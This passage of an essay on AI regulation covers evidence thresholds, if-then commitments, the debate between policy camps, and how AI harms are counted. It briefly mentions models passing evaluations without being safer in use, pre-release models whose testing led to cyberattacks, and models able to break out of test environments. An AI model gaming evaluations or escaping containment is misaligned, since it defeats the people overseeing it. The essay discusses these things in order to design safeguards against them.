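Amy Orben and Nathan Matias, who also called for harm registries, propose that the evidence required before acting should depend partly on how companies behave. The University of Cambridge reports that they call this a "minimum viable evidence" system. Researchers often need proof that a technology is harmful before they can test ways of making it safer. Orben and Matias would run both kinds of research in parallel and adjust how much evidence a test requires. The requirement would fall if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret. "Science courts", their term for panels of affected people, members of the public or experts assembled for a rapid assessment, could set the level.

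There are two separate reasons to lower the bar for a company that withholds data. One is that silence is itself some evidence. Suppose 20% of products are harmful, that companies with a harmful product withhold data 80% of the time, and that other companies do so 40% of the time to protect privacy or trade secrets. Among companies that withhold, the share with a harmful product is

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.

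Secrecy raises the probability of harm from 20% to 33%, which is a reason to investigate further but does not establish harm. A company that benefits from uncertainty will also have an incentive to keep its data to itself, and requiring less evidence before acting removes that benefit.

The proposal applies to testing remedies, such as switching off endless scrolling for some users, so a mistake would usually do little harm. It would be much riskier as a rule for bans, because a government could prohibit a harmless product to punish its maker. Even for tests, somebody has to decide what counts as obstruction. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's review was that the evidence could help competitors. A panel might accept that reason if a second outside reviewer could see the same data in confidence. Without a provision like this, companies with good reasons for secrecy would face the same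 penalty as companies with something to hide.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company or government writes down in advance which finding will trigger which action. For example, Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for any model that can give significant help with biological weapons. Bommasani's group recommended such protocols in *Science* and noted that governments already use them in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether AI will have a particular ability in three years can still agree on what should happen if it does. The commitment also keeps either side from changing the standard after seeing the result.

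Whether a commitment to add safeguards takes effect depends heavily on how its condition is worded. Suppose one rule requires safeguards if a trial shows that AI increases novices' success, and another requires them unless a trial has ruled out a doubling. The Active Site trial, whose interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, would trigger the second rule but not the first. A commitment should therefore specify the size of the trial and which end of the interval counts. It should also state which finding would allow the company to remove the safeguards, or a precaution based on an old model might last indefinitely.

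Companies may also learn to pass the test without making their models safer in use. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes how developers can do this when they know what evaluators look for. A trigger based on a single published benchmark would encourage this. Evaluators could keep some test questions secret, change them often, and check afterwards whether models that passed caused fewer problems in use.

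A trigger that applies only when a company releases a model can also come too late. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, experiments at AI companies with models that weren't yet public led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, similar to the rules for other dangerous experiments. An if-then commitment could cover the period before release by requiring, for example, that a model able to break out of ordinary test environments run only on machines with no internet connection.

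### Where the positions meet

The two main camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In the 2024 article, Bommasani's group proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, that Casper and colleagues found easy to agree with but too vague to use. By 2025 the group was recommending that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both officials and the public. It also wanted more testing before release, more monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. Researchers need this protection because many AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which researchers must do to find out how easily a criminal could. Many of the group's recommendations overlap with the 15 goals that Casper and colleagues proposed.

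The threshold rule explains the agreement. Disclosure imposes little burden and prevents some damage, so even people who think the danger is unlikely have reason to support it. It also narrows the range of probability estimates, which makes later decisions easier. Castro opposes slowing AI down but likewise supports testing, monitoring and accountability.

Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues still disagree about which companies should have duties. Bommasani's group warns against relying only on the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to danger. Casper and colleagues accept that it is a rough measure but defend it as perhaps the only workable one until governments can evaluate models themselves. This disagreement is about timing and should fade as government institutes improve their tests. In the meantime, a computing threshold makes sense for a duty to register,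 because a company wrongly covered would only have to do some paperwork, but mistakes would do far more harm if the threshold triggered a ban.

The disagreement is harder to resolve for measures between a report and a ban. Compulsory audits, research protocols and the power to order a shutdown all govern how a company works, so Casper and colleagues could call them process rules. But an audit that a company must pass before release can block a product as effectively as a ban. Estimating how much harm each measure would do if used needlessly would be more useful than arguing about its category. A power to shut a model down does little harm until an official uses it, so the law could grant the power on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for each use.

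Casado's position remains the furthest from the others, because he would want evidence of marginal risk before any new kind of regulation. He and Casper et al. could test their disagreement by seeing whether companies' voluntary commitments lead them to publish enough for outsiders to estimate marginal risk. If they do, disclosure laws would add little. If outsiders still can't estimate it after several years, his condition would permanently block new kinds of regulation.

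### Measuring harm independently

Disclosure is only worthwhile if someone can interpret what companies disclose. In the invented example, the threshold for requiring reports was 2% because the reports let the authorities prevent a tenth of the damage. If the reports were so hard to interpret that they helped prevent only a hundredth, the threshold would be 20%, and the official who thought the danger was 10% likely should no longer require them.

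Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that most reporting schemes count harms without counting the opportunities for harm. Self-driving cars are the exception, because American regulators can get data on both crashes and miles driven, which lets them compare crash rates between companies and over time. In hiring, more than 90% of employers that use applicant-tracking software rely on it for the first round of screening, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI influences because employers don't have to report this.

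Choosing what to count is difficult even where records are good. Santoro lists three options for AI in hospitals. Regulators could divide injuries by every output a model produces, by every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, or by every patient visit in which a model is running. Suppose a hospital records 12 injuries in a year, along with 600,000 outputs, 30,000 decisions and 6,000 visits:

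| Denominator | Injuries per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2 |
| Decisions with AI advice | 40 |
| Patient visits | 200 |

A company would prefer the first figure. It could halve that figure by having the model produce twice as many outputs, with no clinician reading the extra ones, but this wouldn't make anyone safer. Counting decisions comes closest to the point where AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't yet mark which decisions involved it. Santoro also wants the rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group.

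Measuring AI's effect also requires the injury rate for similar decisions made without it. If clinicians without AI injured patients in 45 of every 100,000 such decisions, a rate of 40 with AI would be a slight improvement, but if they did so in 20, it would be a serious problem. Santoro makes this point and treats the comparison with unassisted care as a separate task. A reporting law could make that task easier by requiring hospitals to record the same outcomes for decisions made with and without AI.

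In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) propose a standardized system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. Verification matters because a company that classifies its own incidents has to decide whether each borderline case counts as a harm, and its errors will tend to favour it. An auditor could reassess a random sample of the cases the company had classed as harmless, without knowing the company's answer. If the auditor found that 50 of 1,000 sampled cases were harmful, and the company had dismissed 200,000 cases that year, its reports would be missing about 10,000 harms.
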